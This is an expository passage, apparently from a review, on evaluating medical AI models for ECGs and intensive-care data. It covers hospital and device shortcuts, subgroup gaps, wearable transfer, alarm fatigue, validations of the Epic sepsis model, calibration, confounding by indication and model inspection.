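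To calculate the AUROC, compare each of the 450 patients who have the disease with each of the 1,550 who don't, which makes 697,500 pairs:

- In 380,000 pairs, the sick patient is at A and the healthy one is at B, so the order is right.
- In 30,000 pairs, the sick patient is at B and the healthy one is at A, so the order is wrong.
- In 287,500 pairs, both patients are at the same hospital. They have the same score, which counts as half right.

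The AUROC is (380,000 + 143,750) / 697,500, or 0.75, even though the model has no information about the heart. Making sure that no patient is in both the training and test sets doesn't expose the problem, because both sets include patients from both hospitals. A calibration check doesn't expose it either, because the predicted risks match the actual disease rates of 40% at A and 5% at B.

Scoring each hospital separately exposes this shortcut, because the model's AUROC within each is 0.5. Testing at a third hospital left out of training also exposes it, although a drop there could also have other causes. The most specific test is to reverse the link between hospital and disease by choosing test patients so that 5% at A and 40% at B have the disease. The model's AUROC then falls to 0.25, whereas a model that detected the disease would score about the same as before.

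*PhysioTRACE* (2026) applies this kind of test to ECG foundation models. It keeps the number of ECGs from each device and the number with the condition fixed, and varies only the link between device and condition until it reverses. In its natural data, the odds of having the condition were 11 to 12 times as high with one device as with the other, so the example above, with an odds ratio of 12.7, is plausible.

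Among patients with the same diagnosis label, a probe identified the device from the models' frozen representations with an AUROC of 0.959 for ECGFounder and 0.897 for CLEF-Small, a single-lead model. The CLEF-Small score was 0.147 higher than the score from the label, age and sex alone. A disease classifier may not use this information, so the reversal test is also needed.

The device information is hard to delete. After the researchers removed the one direction in CLEF-Small's representation that best identified the device, a new probe still identified the device with an AUROC of 0.830. The deletion also removed information useful for diagnosis. Balancing the devices and diagnoses in the training data may work better if there are enough patients of each kind.

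Classifiers built on the version of ECG-JEPA that groups ECGs by dataset could rely on similar shortcuts. So could intensive-care models that learn when staff make chart entries, such as PULSE-ICU.

### Age, sex and ethnicity

An average score can hide poor results for a particular group. *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?* (Patel, An and Chen, 2026) compared models that predict heart failure in 187,694 high-risk patients, using the C-index, a measure related to AUROC that takes time into account. The C-index is the share of patient pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who developed heart failure first, counting only pairs in which one patient is known to have developed it first.

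| Model | C-index | Largest gap between White, Black and Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet1D, a small network trained from scratch | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| ECG-FM, pretrained and frozen | 0.791 | 0.028 |
| ECG-FM, trained from scratch | 0.789 | 0.055 |

Pretraining seems to have halved ECG-FM's racial gap. But ResNet1D was more accurate in all three groups, so switching to the pretrained model would narrow the gap while lowering accuracy for every group. The gaps are also uncertain, because Asian patients were only 3% of the total and had about 400 cases of heart failure, or roughly 40 in each of the ten test sets. Patel and colleagues did not test whether the differences in the gaps were statistically significant. They froze the pretrained encoder but trained the other two networks fully, which may account for part of the result. The gap between men and women was below 0.01 for every model.

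A model's performance can vary more between hospitals than between demographic groups. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) reports an AUROC for detecting weak pumping of the heart of 0.873 in men and 0.879 in women, but a range of 0.836 to 0.917 across three US hospital systems. The AUROC was also 0.917 in Hispanic patients and 0.849 in non-Hispanic White patients, but if these groups mostly attended different hospitals, differences between the hospitals could explain part of this gap. The model found every case among 70 patients of other or multiple races, but there were only about five, too few to show how well it works in that group.

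The youngest and oldest patients are a more consistent concern. *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (2026) reports AUROCs and specificities above 90% for ages 10 to 90. In children under 10, the AUROC was 88% and the specificity was 78%, so 22% of those without a diagnosis got a false alarm. The specificity was 85% in patients over 90. The AUROC differed by only 0.8% between the sexes.

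A model can have good reason to represent age or sex. Normal QT intervals are slightly longer in women, and a heart rate that is healthy in a baby is alarming in an adult, so a model without this information would misjudge some patients. *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (2026) adds age and sex to predictors from an ECG foundation model, and the resulting model beat a comparison model in 14 of 16 subgroup comparisons. This doesn't show that it performs about equally well in every group, however.

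The information becomes harmful when its link with the label is an artefact. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work in which Alzheimer's classifiers used sex and race as shortcuts, through cues in brain scans that people couldn't see. Suppose 10% of men and 10% of women have a heart disease, but doctors miss three in ten of the women's cases. The records then show 10% for men and 7% for women. A model that fits these records well will underestimate women's risk, but will appear perfectly calibrated for both sexes when tested on the same kind of records. To find the error, researchers need an independent reference, such as an echocardiogram for every patient regardless of what the doctor suspected.

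Deleting age or sex from the representation wouldn't correct the missed diagnoses. It could also remove useful information about disease, especially in models that store disease information together with age or sex, as some EEG models do with age.

### Consumer devices and missing leads

Moving a model to smartwatches, patches or handheld recorders changes both the equipment and the patients. In *Stability and Individuality of ECG Foundation Model Embeddings*, Akalin and Domanska-Akalin (2026) ran ECGFounder on daily recordings from a consumer six-lead device over about three to four weeks. The representations stayed stable and clearly separated the participants, but there were only two, a healthy man and a healthy woman, so the separation could simply reflect sex. The study did not test any diagnosis.

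In *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) tested diagnoses by fine-tuning seven published foundation models on 12-lead ECGs and applying them without retraining to single-lead recordings from a handheld device and an adhesive patch. They also tested their own model, RELAY. The table gives AUROCs for RELAY and three of the other models. The first column averages 24 clinical tasks, while the device columns cover only heart rhythm and extra beats, so the models' rankings within each column are more informative than the changes across a row.

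| Model | 12 leads, 24 tasks | Handheld device | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-CPC | 0.897 | 0.594 | 0.566 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.892 | 0.808 | 0.704 |
| ECGFounder | 0.890 | 0.806 | 0.632 |
| RELAY | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.815 |

ECG-CPC was the best model on 12-lead ECGs but did little better than guessing on ECGs from the wearable patch. Its 12-lead benchmark score would have been a poor basis for a hospital to choose it for use with a wearable device.

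Much of the loss comes from how engineers handle the missing leads. Six of the seven published models need 12 inputs, so the researchers filled the empty ones with zeros. A row of zeros represents a lead with no electrical activity, which was rare or absent in the training data. RELAY instead represents only the leads that exist, and was pretrained on random subsets of leads. In a controlled comparison, filling the missing leads with zeros lowered RELAY's AUROC by about 0.06, and most of that drop came from using zeros when the model was in use rather than during pretraining. If engineers know the device in advance, they can train a model for it. In a 2021 competition, models trained for two leads scored within 2% of those trained for 12.

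Alarm thresholds transferred even worse than rankings. Coppola and colleagues chose thresholds that gave 90% specificity on 12-lead ECGs and applied them unchanged to recordings from the devices. Four of the published models flagged almost every recording as atrial fibrillation, and three detected no more than 11% of the cases on the handheld device. RELAY detected 98.7% of those cases but raised false alarms on nearly 60% of the recordings without atrial fibrillation. Any of these models would need a new threshold, set using labelled recordings from the device.

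### Swapped leads, noise and deliberate changes

Mislabelling a lead can reduce a model's performance as much as losing one. The patch's lead matches none of the standard 12, so the researchers entered the same recordings under each label in turn. Depending on the label, ECGFounder's AUROC ranged from 0.516 to 0.739 and ST-MEM's from 0.500 to 0.820.

In a clinic, leads are usually swapped or inverted because an electrode was misplaced. Swapping the two arm electrodes turns lead I upside down and makes leads II and III trade places. Software can make the same changes to any stored ECG, so developers can easily test a model on cases where they know the right answer. RELAY ignores lead labels, so it is unaffected when two leads trade places, but an inverted lead can still affect it. Ignoring the labels may also discard useful information, because the leads that show a raised ST segment indicate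 which artery is blocked. Adding labels lowered performance in the researchers' tests, but those tests covered only six rhythm and conduction diagnoses.

Researchers usually test robustness to noise by corrupting clean recordings while keeping the decision thresholds fixed. *TRACE* (2026) does this with random noise, a slow drift like that caused by breathing, and the loss of two random leads. The drift changed the ranking of the models most. Under drift, the F1 scores of the models trained in the same way ranged from about 0.23 to 0.50 on two of the three datasets. The simulation is harsher than reality in one respect, because it adds the same drift to all 12 leads, whereas a real disturbance shared equally by leads I and II would cancel out in lead III. Many ECG systems also filter out drift this slow before a model receives the signal.

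Developers can make a model more robust to damaged signals by including them in its training. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (*TolerantECG*, 2025) trained a foundation model on noisy recordings and ECGs with missing leads, alongside text descriptions. The model ranked first or second across the signal conditions they tested on PTB-XL.

A model that handles accidental changes to a recording may still fail when the changes are deliberate. Someone who can query a model may be able to find an alteration that looks harmless to a cardiologist but changes the model's diagnosis. Researchers have demonstrated such alterations against ordinary ECG classifiers. The tests of foundation models described here use random noise and missing leads, so they don't measure this risk. If several clinical tools share an encoder, one altered recording might cause errors in all of them.

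## Turning forecasts into alarms and treatment decisions

A forecast helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. In the simplest arrangement, software alerts a nurse whenever a new risk score exceeds a threshold. A model with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts, because the AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the event is.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a model checks patients' risk 1,000 times, and a dangerous event follows 2% of those checks. The model has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it raises an alarm before 80% of the events, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it stays silent at 90% of the other checks.

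- Of the 20 checks that precede an event, 16 produce an alarm and 4 do not.
- Of the 980 checks that do not, 98 produce a false alarm.

That makes 114 alarms, of which 16, or 14%, are right. This share is the positive predictive value. In general:

share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × frequency / [sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency)]

The model in this example is good. Its AUROC is about 0.93 if the scores of patients with and without the event follow bell curves of equal width. Raising the threshold enough to cut the false alarms from 98 to 16 would lower sensitivity to about 49%, so the model would miss about half the events, and most of its alarms would still be false.

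Frequent checks make the problem worse. If a model scores every patient every 15 minutes and warns only about the next few hours, most of its checks will come when nothing is about to happen, even in patients who later fall ill. If an event follows 0.2% of checks instead of 2%, 1.6% of alarms will be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

### Alarm fatigue

Intensive-care staff already work among many alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco for a month and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Including silent text messages on the monitors, the total was nearly seven times that number. Nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and found that 88.8% were false. Some of these false alarms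 occurred because the monitor missed small QRS complexes in one lead that were clear in another.

An alarm can also be correct but require no response. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Engineers therefore distinguish true alarms from actionable ones, which require someone to intervene within a certain time. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms are actionable. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) reports a figure below 1% in a children's hospital, where nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond.

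A false alarm takes a minute to check, and it also makes staff less likely to respond to the next one. This loss of sensitivity is called alarm fatigue. Staff respond late, silence alarms without looking at the patient, or turn them off. Drew and colleagues describe a death, widely reported in 2010, in which a monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped, and nobody on the unit remembered hearing them. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an intensive-care nurse describes a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly fell. The pressure alarm was off, so she noticed too late to prevent a poor recovery.

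### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, sells one of the bedside prediction models that outside researchers have tested most. Neither of its two versions is a foundation model, but a hospital would face the same problems with alerts from any model. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. That version used a form of logistic regression to give every patient a new score every 15 minutes.

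The best-known test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The model's AUROC was 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

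Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the tool's lower accuracy in practice to the labels. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns partly to predict what doctors are about to do, and the first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. The Michigan team excluded scores from after the clinician had acted, because an alert at that point would add no new information.

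*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the university had already paused the sepsis alerts in April 2020, within weeks of its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. A later test in two county emergency departments, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that random alerts would have had similar specificity to the model's.

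In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses boosted trees and lets each hospital tune it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 organisations still had the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version in 227,091 hospital visits after local tuning. The table shows their results with each threshold set to catch 60% of the cases.

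| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case in the next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, up from 33% in 2021, while the share of flagged patients who had sepsis barely changed, from 12% to 13%. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. Thresholds varied widely between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer cases than intended.

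The last row counts every score above the threshold, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of counting in 31,951 Boston-area hospitalisations. The second version had an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one when counted per patient, but an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one when counted per prediction.

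Counting per patient, the usual method, makes a model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, which left out false alarms from earlier in the stay. For everyone else they took the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Wong and colleagues' AUROCs per prediction were higher, at 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis in the next four hours. Local tuning may account for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so giving higher scores to new arrivals, who are more likely to develop sepsis, did not raise the model's AUROC.

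Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it first sounds. In Wong and colleagues' simulation, an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, the same mute lowered the AUROC to 0.53, close to guessing. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, and the mute that follows can silence a later, correct alert.

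Live alerts can also distort tests of a model's accuracy. The standard research definition of sepsis requires a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, a doubtful case can be counted as confirmed sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem because their hospitals had not yet shown the scores to staff.

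### Checking and repairing probabilities

A hospital can choose its alarm threshold by weighing the harm of a missed event against the harm of a false alarm. If a missed event does nine times as much harm, an alarm is worthwhile when the risk *p* satisfies 9 × *p* > 1 − *p*, which means a risk above 10%. This works only if the forecasts are well calibrated, so the hospital has to check their calibration on its own patients.

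The first check is to compare the average forecast with the observed rate. Li and colleagues did this for ICare-DT's forecasts of vital signs. The average forecast was 91% to 105% of the observed rate for the next 6 or 12 hours, but 68% to 89% for the next 24 or 48 hours. Errors can cancel out in an average, so they also sorted the forecasts into ten groups and compared each group's average with its outcomes. A third check is to fit the recalibration line described for transferred models. In a well-calibrated model, the intercept is close to 0 and the slope is close to 1.

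If the errors don't follow a line, developers can use isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher forecast should never mean a lower risk. Suppose four groups of 100 patients have forecasts of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and that 4, 12, 10 and 30 patients in them have the event. The third group has fewer events than the second despite its higher forecast, so the method merges the two and gives both their combined rate of 11%. The corrected forecasts are 4%, 11%, 11% and 30%.

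This flexibility can produce a forecast of exactly zero for a group without any events, which makes the −log *p* loss infinite if a future patient in that group has the event. Li and colleagues fitted their isotonic corrections on separate validation patients and kept the probabilities away from zero. The size of the loss then depended on how close to zero they let the probabilities get, so they interpreted only whether the loss rose or fell.

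### Scores that flip

Two models can be equally accurate even if one gives much more erratic scores. If a patient's predicted risk goes from 30% to 60% and back within ten minutes while their condition stays the same, a nurse who checks during the spike will be misled, and anyone who keeps watching will stop trusting the score.

Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, introduced a benchmark called CAREBench that measures this. For each patient, software takes all pairs of times *t* and *t′* that are at most ten minutes apart and averages the rate at which the risk score *f* changed between them:

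L = average of |f(t) − f(t′)| / |t − t′|

A lower value means a steadier score. For scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3 at five-minute intervals, the three rates are 0.06, 0.06 and 0 per minute, and their average is 0.04. Keoliya and colleagues also count flips, the times the score crosses the alarm threshold of 0.5 in either direction, and there are two in this example.

One study compared six models on six tasks, including predicting sepsis, death in hospital and dangerous potassium levels. Models based on decision trees were generally stable, partly because they used summary statistics that one new measurement hardly changes. Qwen3-32B, a general language model given the records as text, had the least stable scores on every task. Its potassium predictions flipped an average of 2.8 times per patient, compared with 0.6 for the tree-based models. But it had the highest AUROC of the six for death in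 hospital, at 0.86. Its exact stability scores are uncertain, because the main results give 10.7 for potassium and the appendix gives 0.28. Some of the instability may come from settings that made its output partly random, so the same record could produce different risk estimates.

A steady score isn't necessarily a good one, since a model that always gave every patient the same risk would be perfectly stable. The measure also penalises a model when its scores correctly follow a real change. If the scores in the example had risen from 0.3 to 0.45 to 0.6 because the patient was deteriorating, L would be 0.03, nearly as bad as for the patient with erratic scores. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adjusting the measure for changes in the patient's condition. A hospital can also reduce flips without changing the model by starting an alarm at 0.6 and ending it only when the score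 falls below 0.4, although a higher starting point delays some true alarms.

### Letting the model abstain

Sometimes it is safest for a model to give no score, and the simplest rule is to withhold scores until certain measurements are available. The second version of Epic's sepsis model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Epic recommends discarding those scores. But in Wong and colleagues' study, between 10% and 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria before the model had produced a usable score, and the study excluded them. If they counted as missed, a sensitivity of 60% would fall to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Some were probably so ill on arrival that no alert was necessary, but a hospital should still know how many patients the model doesn't cover.

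A more general rule is to abstain when a patient looks unlike those the model has learned from. One way to do this is conformal prediction. Developers choose a measure of strangeness, such as the distance from a patient's representation to the nearest ones in the training data, and calculate it for a separate set of *n* past patients. For a new patient:

p-value = (1 + number of past patients at least as strange) / (n + 1)

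If 9 of 999 past patients are at least as strange as a new patient, the new patient's p-value is 1%. A model that abstains from giving a score when the p-value is below 5% will abstain for at most about 5% of new patients, as long as they resemble the past ones. If it abstains much more often, the patients or the equipment has probably changed.

Abstention can make a model's results look better by leaving out the difficult patients, who may also be the sickest. Researchers should therefore report what share of patients received no score and what happened to them. Abstention also depends on the encoder's representation, because a patient will look ordinary if the encoder has discarded whatever makes them unusual.

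### ICare-DT and the value of new data

Bedside models update their forecasts as new measurements arrive, but a later forecast can improve simply because the event is closer. Li and colleagues designed their tests of ICare-DT to separate this effect from the benefit of the new measurements. They call the model a digital twin, meaning a model of one patient that incorporates the patient's own data as they arrive. They trained it on 140,473 stays in eICU. Every hour, a small transformer reprocesses the patient's record and condenses it into 64 numbers, without changing its weights.

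It uses those numbers to forecast heart rate, breathing rate and two measures of blood oxygen. For each, it predicts which will happen first: the measurement crosses its average in the training data, the patient is discharged from the unit, or the patient dies. A heart rate slightly above average is not an emergency, so these predictions test forecasting but would not be useful as alarms.

The main test had 12 settings, one for each combination of the four vital signs and three time windows. In one window, the model read the record up to hour 12 and predicted whether a crossing would occur in the next six hours. Li and colleagues compared this prediction with the one the same model had made at hour 6 for the same six hours. The table also includes several other comparisons.

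| ICare-DT's updated forecast compared with | Patients | Difference in AUROC | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own forecast at hour 6 | eICU test | +0.073 to +0.153 | Better in 12 of 12 |
| The same model with its input held at hour 6 | eICU validation | +0.080 to +0.146 | Better in 12 of 12 |
| The same model with another patient's new hours | eICU validation | +0.111 to +0.185 | Better in 12 of 12 |
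| The last measured value alone | eICU test | +0.010 to +0.085 | Better in 11 of 12 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | eICU validation | Median −0.012 | Worse in 3 of 12 |
| Its own forecast at hour 6 | MIMIC-IV | +0.025 to +0.114 | Better in 8 of 9 |
| The last measured value alone | MIMIC-IV | Median −0.011 | Better in 1, worse in 2 of 9 |

For the held input, software repeated the hour-6 values and marked them as unmeasured, so the forecast was made just as close to the event as the updated one but without new data. The updated forecast was better, which suggests that the new data matter. However, part of the difference is artificial, because the model was not trained on held inputs, and they made its forecasts slightly worse than the original ones from hour 6.

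The other control tested whether the data had to be the patient's own. Li and colleagues found the person whose 64 numbers at hour 6 were most similar to the patient's and attached that person's later hours to the patient's first six, which made the forecasts much worse. But even without a model, the patient's own last heart rate or oxygen level predicted better than the other person's by a similar amount, 0.115 to 0.188. The control therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything about the patient beyond the latest reading.

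The boosted trees, given the same hours of data, forecast slightly better without any tuning. Pretraining did not clearly help. When Li and colleagues trained the network on MIMIC-IV to predict low blood pressure and kidney injury, starting from ICare-DT's weights gave worse results than starting from random ones, although the two versions also used different learning rates. But adding the pretrained and fine-tuned network's 64 numbers to the trees' inputs raised the AUROC for kidney injury by 0.0035.

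ICare-DT's average forecast of death was 0.23%, while the observed rate was 2.6%. The model has no separate output for death, so Li and colleagues used the largest of its four probabilities that death would come before a crossing or discharge. Recalibration could raise the average to 2.6%, but it wouldn't fully fix the forecasts because it would keep a ranking the model learned for predicting whether death comes first, rather than the overall risk of death.

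### Why a forecast is not treatment advice

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast describes what happens to patients under their usual care, but it doesn't tell a doctor what would happen if the treatment changed. The two can differ greatly because of confounding by indication. In an invented example of 1,000 patients, a drug lowers the risk of death by a fifth, from 50% to 40% in the severely ill and from 5% to 4% in the rest. If doctors give it mainly to the severely ill, treated patients can still die more often than untreated ones.

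| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 180 | 72 | 20 | 10 |
| Less ill | 100 | 4 | 700 | 35 |
| All | 280 | 76 (27%) | 720 | 45 (6%) |

A model that learned from the totals would associate the drug with more than four times the risk of death. That association is useful for forecasting, because treatment is a sign of severe illness, but withholding the drug on that basis would kill patients. Other patients may have a low forecast risk precisely because staff always treat them aggressively, and a doctor who relied on the forecast to treat them less would raise their risk.

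If the record includes severity, researchers can correct the comparison by applying the treated and untreated risks in each severity group to everyone in that group. Treating all 1,000 patients would lead to 112 deaths and treating none to 140. But doctors also react to unrecorded signs, such as a patient's colour, and no calculation can adjust for those. In intensive care the drug also changes the patient's condition, which affects the next dose. A randomised trial avoids the problem because it assigns the drug at random. Li and colleagues report that ICareFM's developers regard separating treatment effects from deterioration as an open problem.

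### A test with known drug effects

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so real records never contain the right answer for an individual. Li and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in which they knew it. They took 140-hour stretches from 400 real eICU records, replaced the treatments with simulated ones and altered the heart rates as if the patients had responded. In the main test the drug was phenylephrine, which narrows blood vessels. If *a(t)* is 1 in an hour with a dose and 0 otherwise, the remaining exposure *e* and the change in heart rate are, leaving other drugs aside:

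e(t) = 0.8 e(t − 1) + a(t − 2)

change = −11.25 × tanh[ z × e(t) / (1 + e(t)) ]

The first line means that a dose starts to act after two hours and its effect then fades by a fifth every hour. The second line limits the change in heart rate to 11.25 beats per minute. The trait *z* differs between patients and can be negative, in which case the heart rate rises. With continuous dosing, *e* approaches 5, so a patient with a trait of 0.6 would have a heart rate about 5 beats per minute lower.

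Each patient received doses at various times between hours 6 and 53, then none until hour 90. The task was to predict how the patient's heart rate over the next 12 hours would differ between continuous dosing and no dosing. The earlier doses gave some information about each patient's trait, but no patient had received continuous dosing.

Li and colleagues first measured how much information the records held, using simple regressions trained on the true effects. The best regression explained about a third of the variation between patients, but only when it used the hours in which the recorded heart rate changed. No regression succeeded in a similar test on creatinine, which changes too rarely in the record.

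They then tested 16 standard methods for estimating treatment effects, which had to learn from doses and heart rates alone. None beat a prediction of zero effect for everyone. The score was the standard deviation of the errors, so predicting zero scores the standard deviation of the true effects, about 3.5 beats per minute. For a method whose predictions have a correlation *r* with the truth and vary *k* times as much, the error relative to predicting zero is:

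√(1 + k² − 2kr)

Two methods had some ability to rank patients, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.31, but in the two main sets of records their predictions varied about 2.5 times as much as the true effects. At a correlation of 0.25, this makes the error about 2.4 times that of predicting zero for every patient. Ideal rescaling would lower the error only to 0.97 times that of predicting zero.

Another method did far better with the same records. Li and colleagues gave it the form of the response, the distribution of the trait and the way the measurements were recorded, but not the true effects. Its predictions had correlations of 0.55 to 0.65 with the true effects and explained 30% to 40% of the variation. The records therefore contained useful information that the standard methods could not apply to the new regimen.

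This doesn't prove the standard methods are poor, because every method had to extrapolate to a regimen that nobody had received, and only one had the correct formula for doing so. Li and colleagues planned an easier test on regimens within the range of the data, but there were too few comparable patients. In real care nobody knows the correct formula, and a method with a wrong one could give wrong predictions with high confidence.

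The benchmark also provides no evidence about phenylephrine's real effects, because Li and colleagues invented the responses. They replaced the doctors' decisions with simulated doses, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a method can overcome real confounding by indication. The timing of measurements didn't depend on the simulated response, whereas staff often check a patient more closely after changing a drug. The altered records passed a realism test, but that test failed to detect when every heart rate was 15 beats per minute too high.

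Li and colleagues also built a method, ICare-RH, that has to learn the drug response from the data. On fully simulated patients, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the truth. Before scoring it on the altered real records, they ran it on copies without any drug effect, where its predictions should have been almost the same for everyone. Instead, the predictions varied 43% to 105% as much as they did on the records with an effect, above the limit of 25%. They apparently reflected something other than a response to the drug, perhaps slow drifts in heart rate, so Li and colleagues stopped the test there.

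## Reasons to inspect the model's internals, and the limits of simple tools

Li and colleagues found the fault in ICare-RH by running it on records where they knew the drug had no effect. Most developers don't have records for which they know a treatment's true effect. They can compare a model's predictions with what happened to past patients, but even if the two agree closely, they can't tell which parts of the signal the model depends on, or whether those parts will mean the same thing at another hospital. Some researchers therefore want to examine the representations and calculations inside the model.

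### Predicting dementia from a normal ECG

In *Electrocardiogram Embeddings Beyond Chronological Age for Prediagnostic Cognitive Impairment and Dementia*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to identify patients who would be diagnosed with cognitive impairment or dementia within ten years. They fine-tuned KED, an ECG foundation model that turns each recording into 768 numbers, on records from a hospital in Seoul. They then tested it on 1,300 cases and 5,200 controls from an affiliated hospital. They used only ECGs that clinicians had read as normal, so a cardiologist cannot check the forecast by looking at the trace.

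| Predictor | AUROC at the second hospital |
|---|---|
| Age alone | 0.809 |
| ECG alone | 0.774 |
| Age and ECG | 0.825 |
| KED's 768 numbers, with age removed | 0.579 |
| ECG alone, with cases and controls of the same age | 0.578 |

The ECG model was a worse predictor than the patient's age. Adding the model to age reduced the false-positive rate from 60.6% to 57.5% at a threshold that catches 95% of cases, but the confidence interval for the reduction includes zero.

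The researchers removed age by fitting a straight line that predicted each of the 768 numbers from age, then subtracting the prediction. A straight line can miss curved relationships, so some information about age may remain. The comparison of people of the same age avoids this problem and gave nearly the same AUROC, so the ECG seems to contain a faint signal beyond age.

The AUROC reported for age alone is puzzling. At the second hospital, the quartiles of age were 64, 72 and 78 for cases and 60, 69 and 79 for controls, so the AUROC for age can't exceed 0.75, however the ages fall within each quarter. Perhaps the patient table and the model used ages from different dates. The same-age comparison is safer to rely on.

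The source of the faint signal is also unclear. It could come from early changes in the heart or its nerves, or from other illnesses, drugs or differences in care. In the age-matched group, future dementia patients had 1.4 to 1.6 times as many ECGs as controls. Both hospitals used the same manufacturer's ECG system, so the second hospital was a weak test for shortcuts that depend on equipment.

### What inspection could add

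Researchers can expose a shortcut by reversing its link with the disease, as in the earlier example of two hospitals with different filters, but only if they already suspect it. Inspecting the model's internals might reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to test for, including one present in both the training and test data. Most tools can only suggest possible shortcuts, though, and researchers then need an experiment to find out whether the model uses them.

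Inspecting a model's internals is most needed for predictions that nobody can verify soon. A dementia forecast, for example, may take ten years to check. Inspection can't confirm the forecast, but it could show that the model is mostly estimating the patient's age, which a doctor can learn without the model. Other predictions can be checked sooner with a test. *ECG-LabWAS* (2026) uses a single ECG lead to look for abnormal laboratory values, which a blood test can confirm within hours. *ECG2Gene* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assesses the risk of carrying inherited cancer genes, which a genetic test can settle.

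An explanation could also help a doctor decide when to overrule the model. If a warning of infarction rests on a burst of muscle noise, the doctor can ignore the warning. But the explanation has to be right for that patient, because a wrong one could lead the doctor to accept a bad prediction or reject a good one. A trial would have to show that doctors are better at choosing which predictions to overrule with the explanation than without it.

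A more practical reason to inspect an encoder is that many tools can share it. KED's representation can be used to estimate dementia risk, age and the probabilities of 105 standard ECG interpretations, so one careful audit could benefit all of these uses. But Kim and colleagues changed KED's weights when they fine-tuned it for dementia, so auditors would have to repeat at least part of their work on the new encoder.

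Finally, a model might have learned some physiology that doctors don't know. For 19 of KED's 105 interpretations, the gap between future dementia patients and controls of the same age widened as the diagnosis approached. Most of these concerned the ST segment and T wave, abnormal rhythms of the upper heart, or infarction. Since clinicians had read the ECGs as normal, a higher probability of infarction means only that a trace slightly resembles one from a patient with an infarction. Kim and colleagues suggest that the nerves controlling the heart may be involved, but they did not measure nerve function and say that their data cannot establish the mechanism. The finding is therefore a hypothesis to test in a new study. It also describes how the two groups differ, and the dementia model may not use those differences.

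### The case against, and the replies

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Medical theories are also often wrong, so a plausible mechanism is weaker evidence than a careful test of whether a treatment or a model works.

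This is a strong argument for trials, but a model is less stable than a drug, which is the same in every hospital. A new ECG machine changes the model's inputs, and fine-tuning changes its weights. Nobody will run a trial after every such change, but inspection could help developers decide which changes are risky enough to need one.

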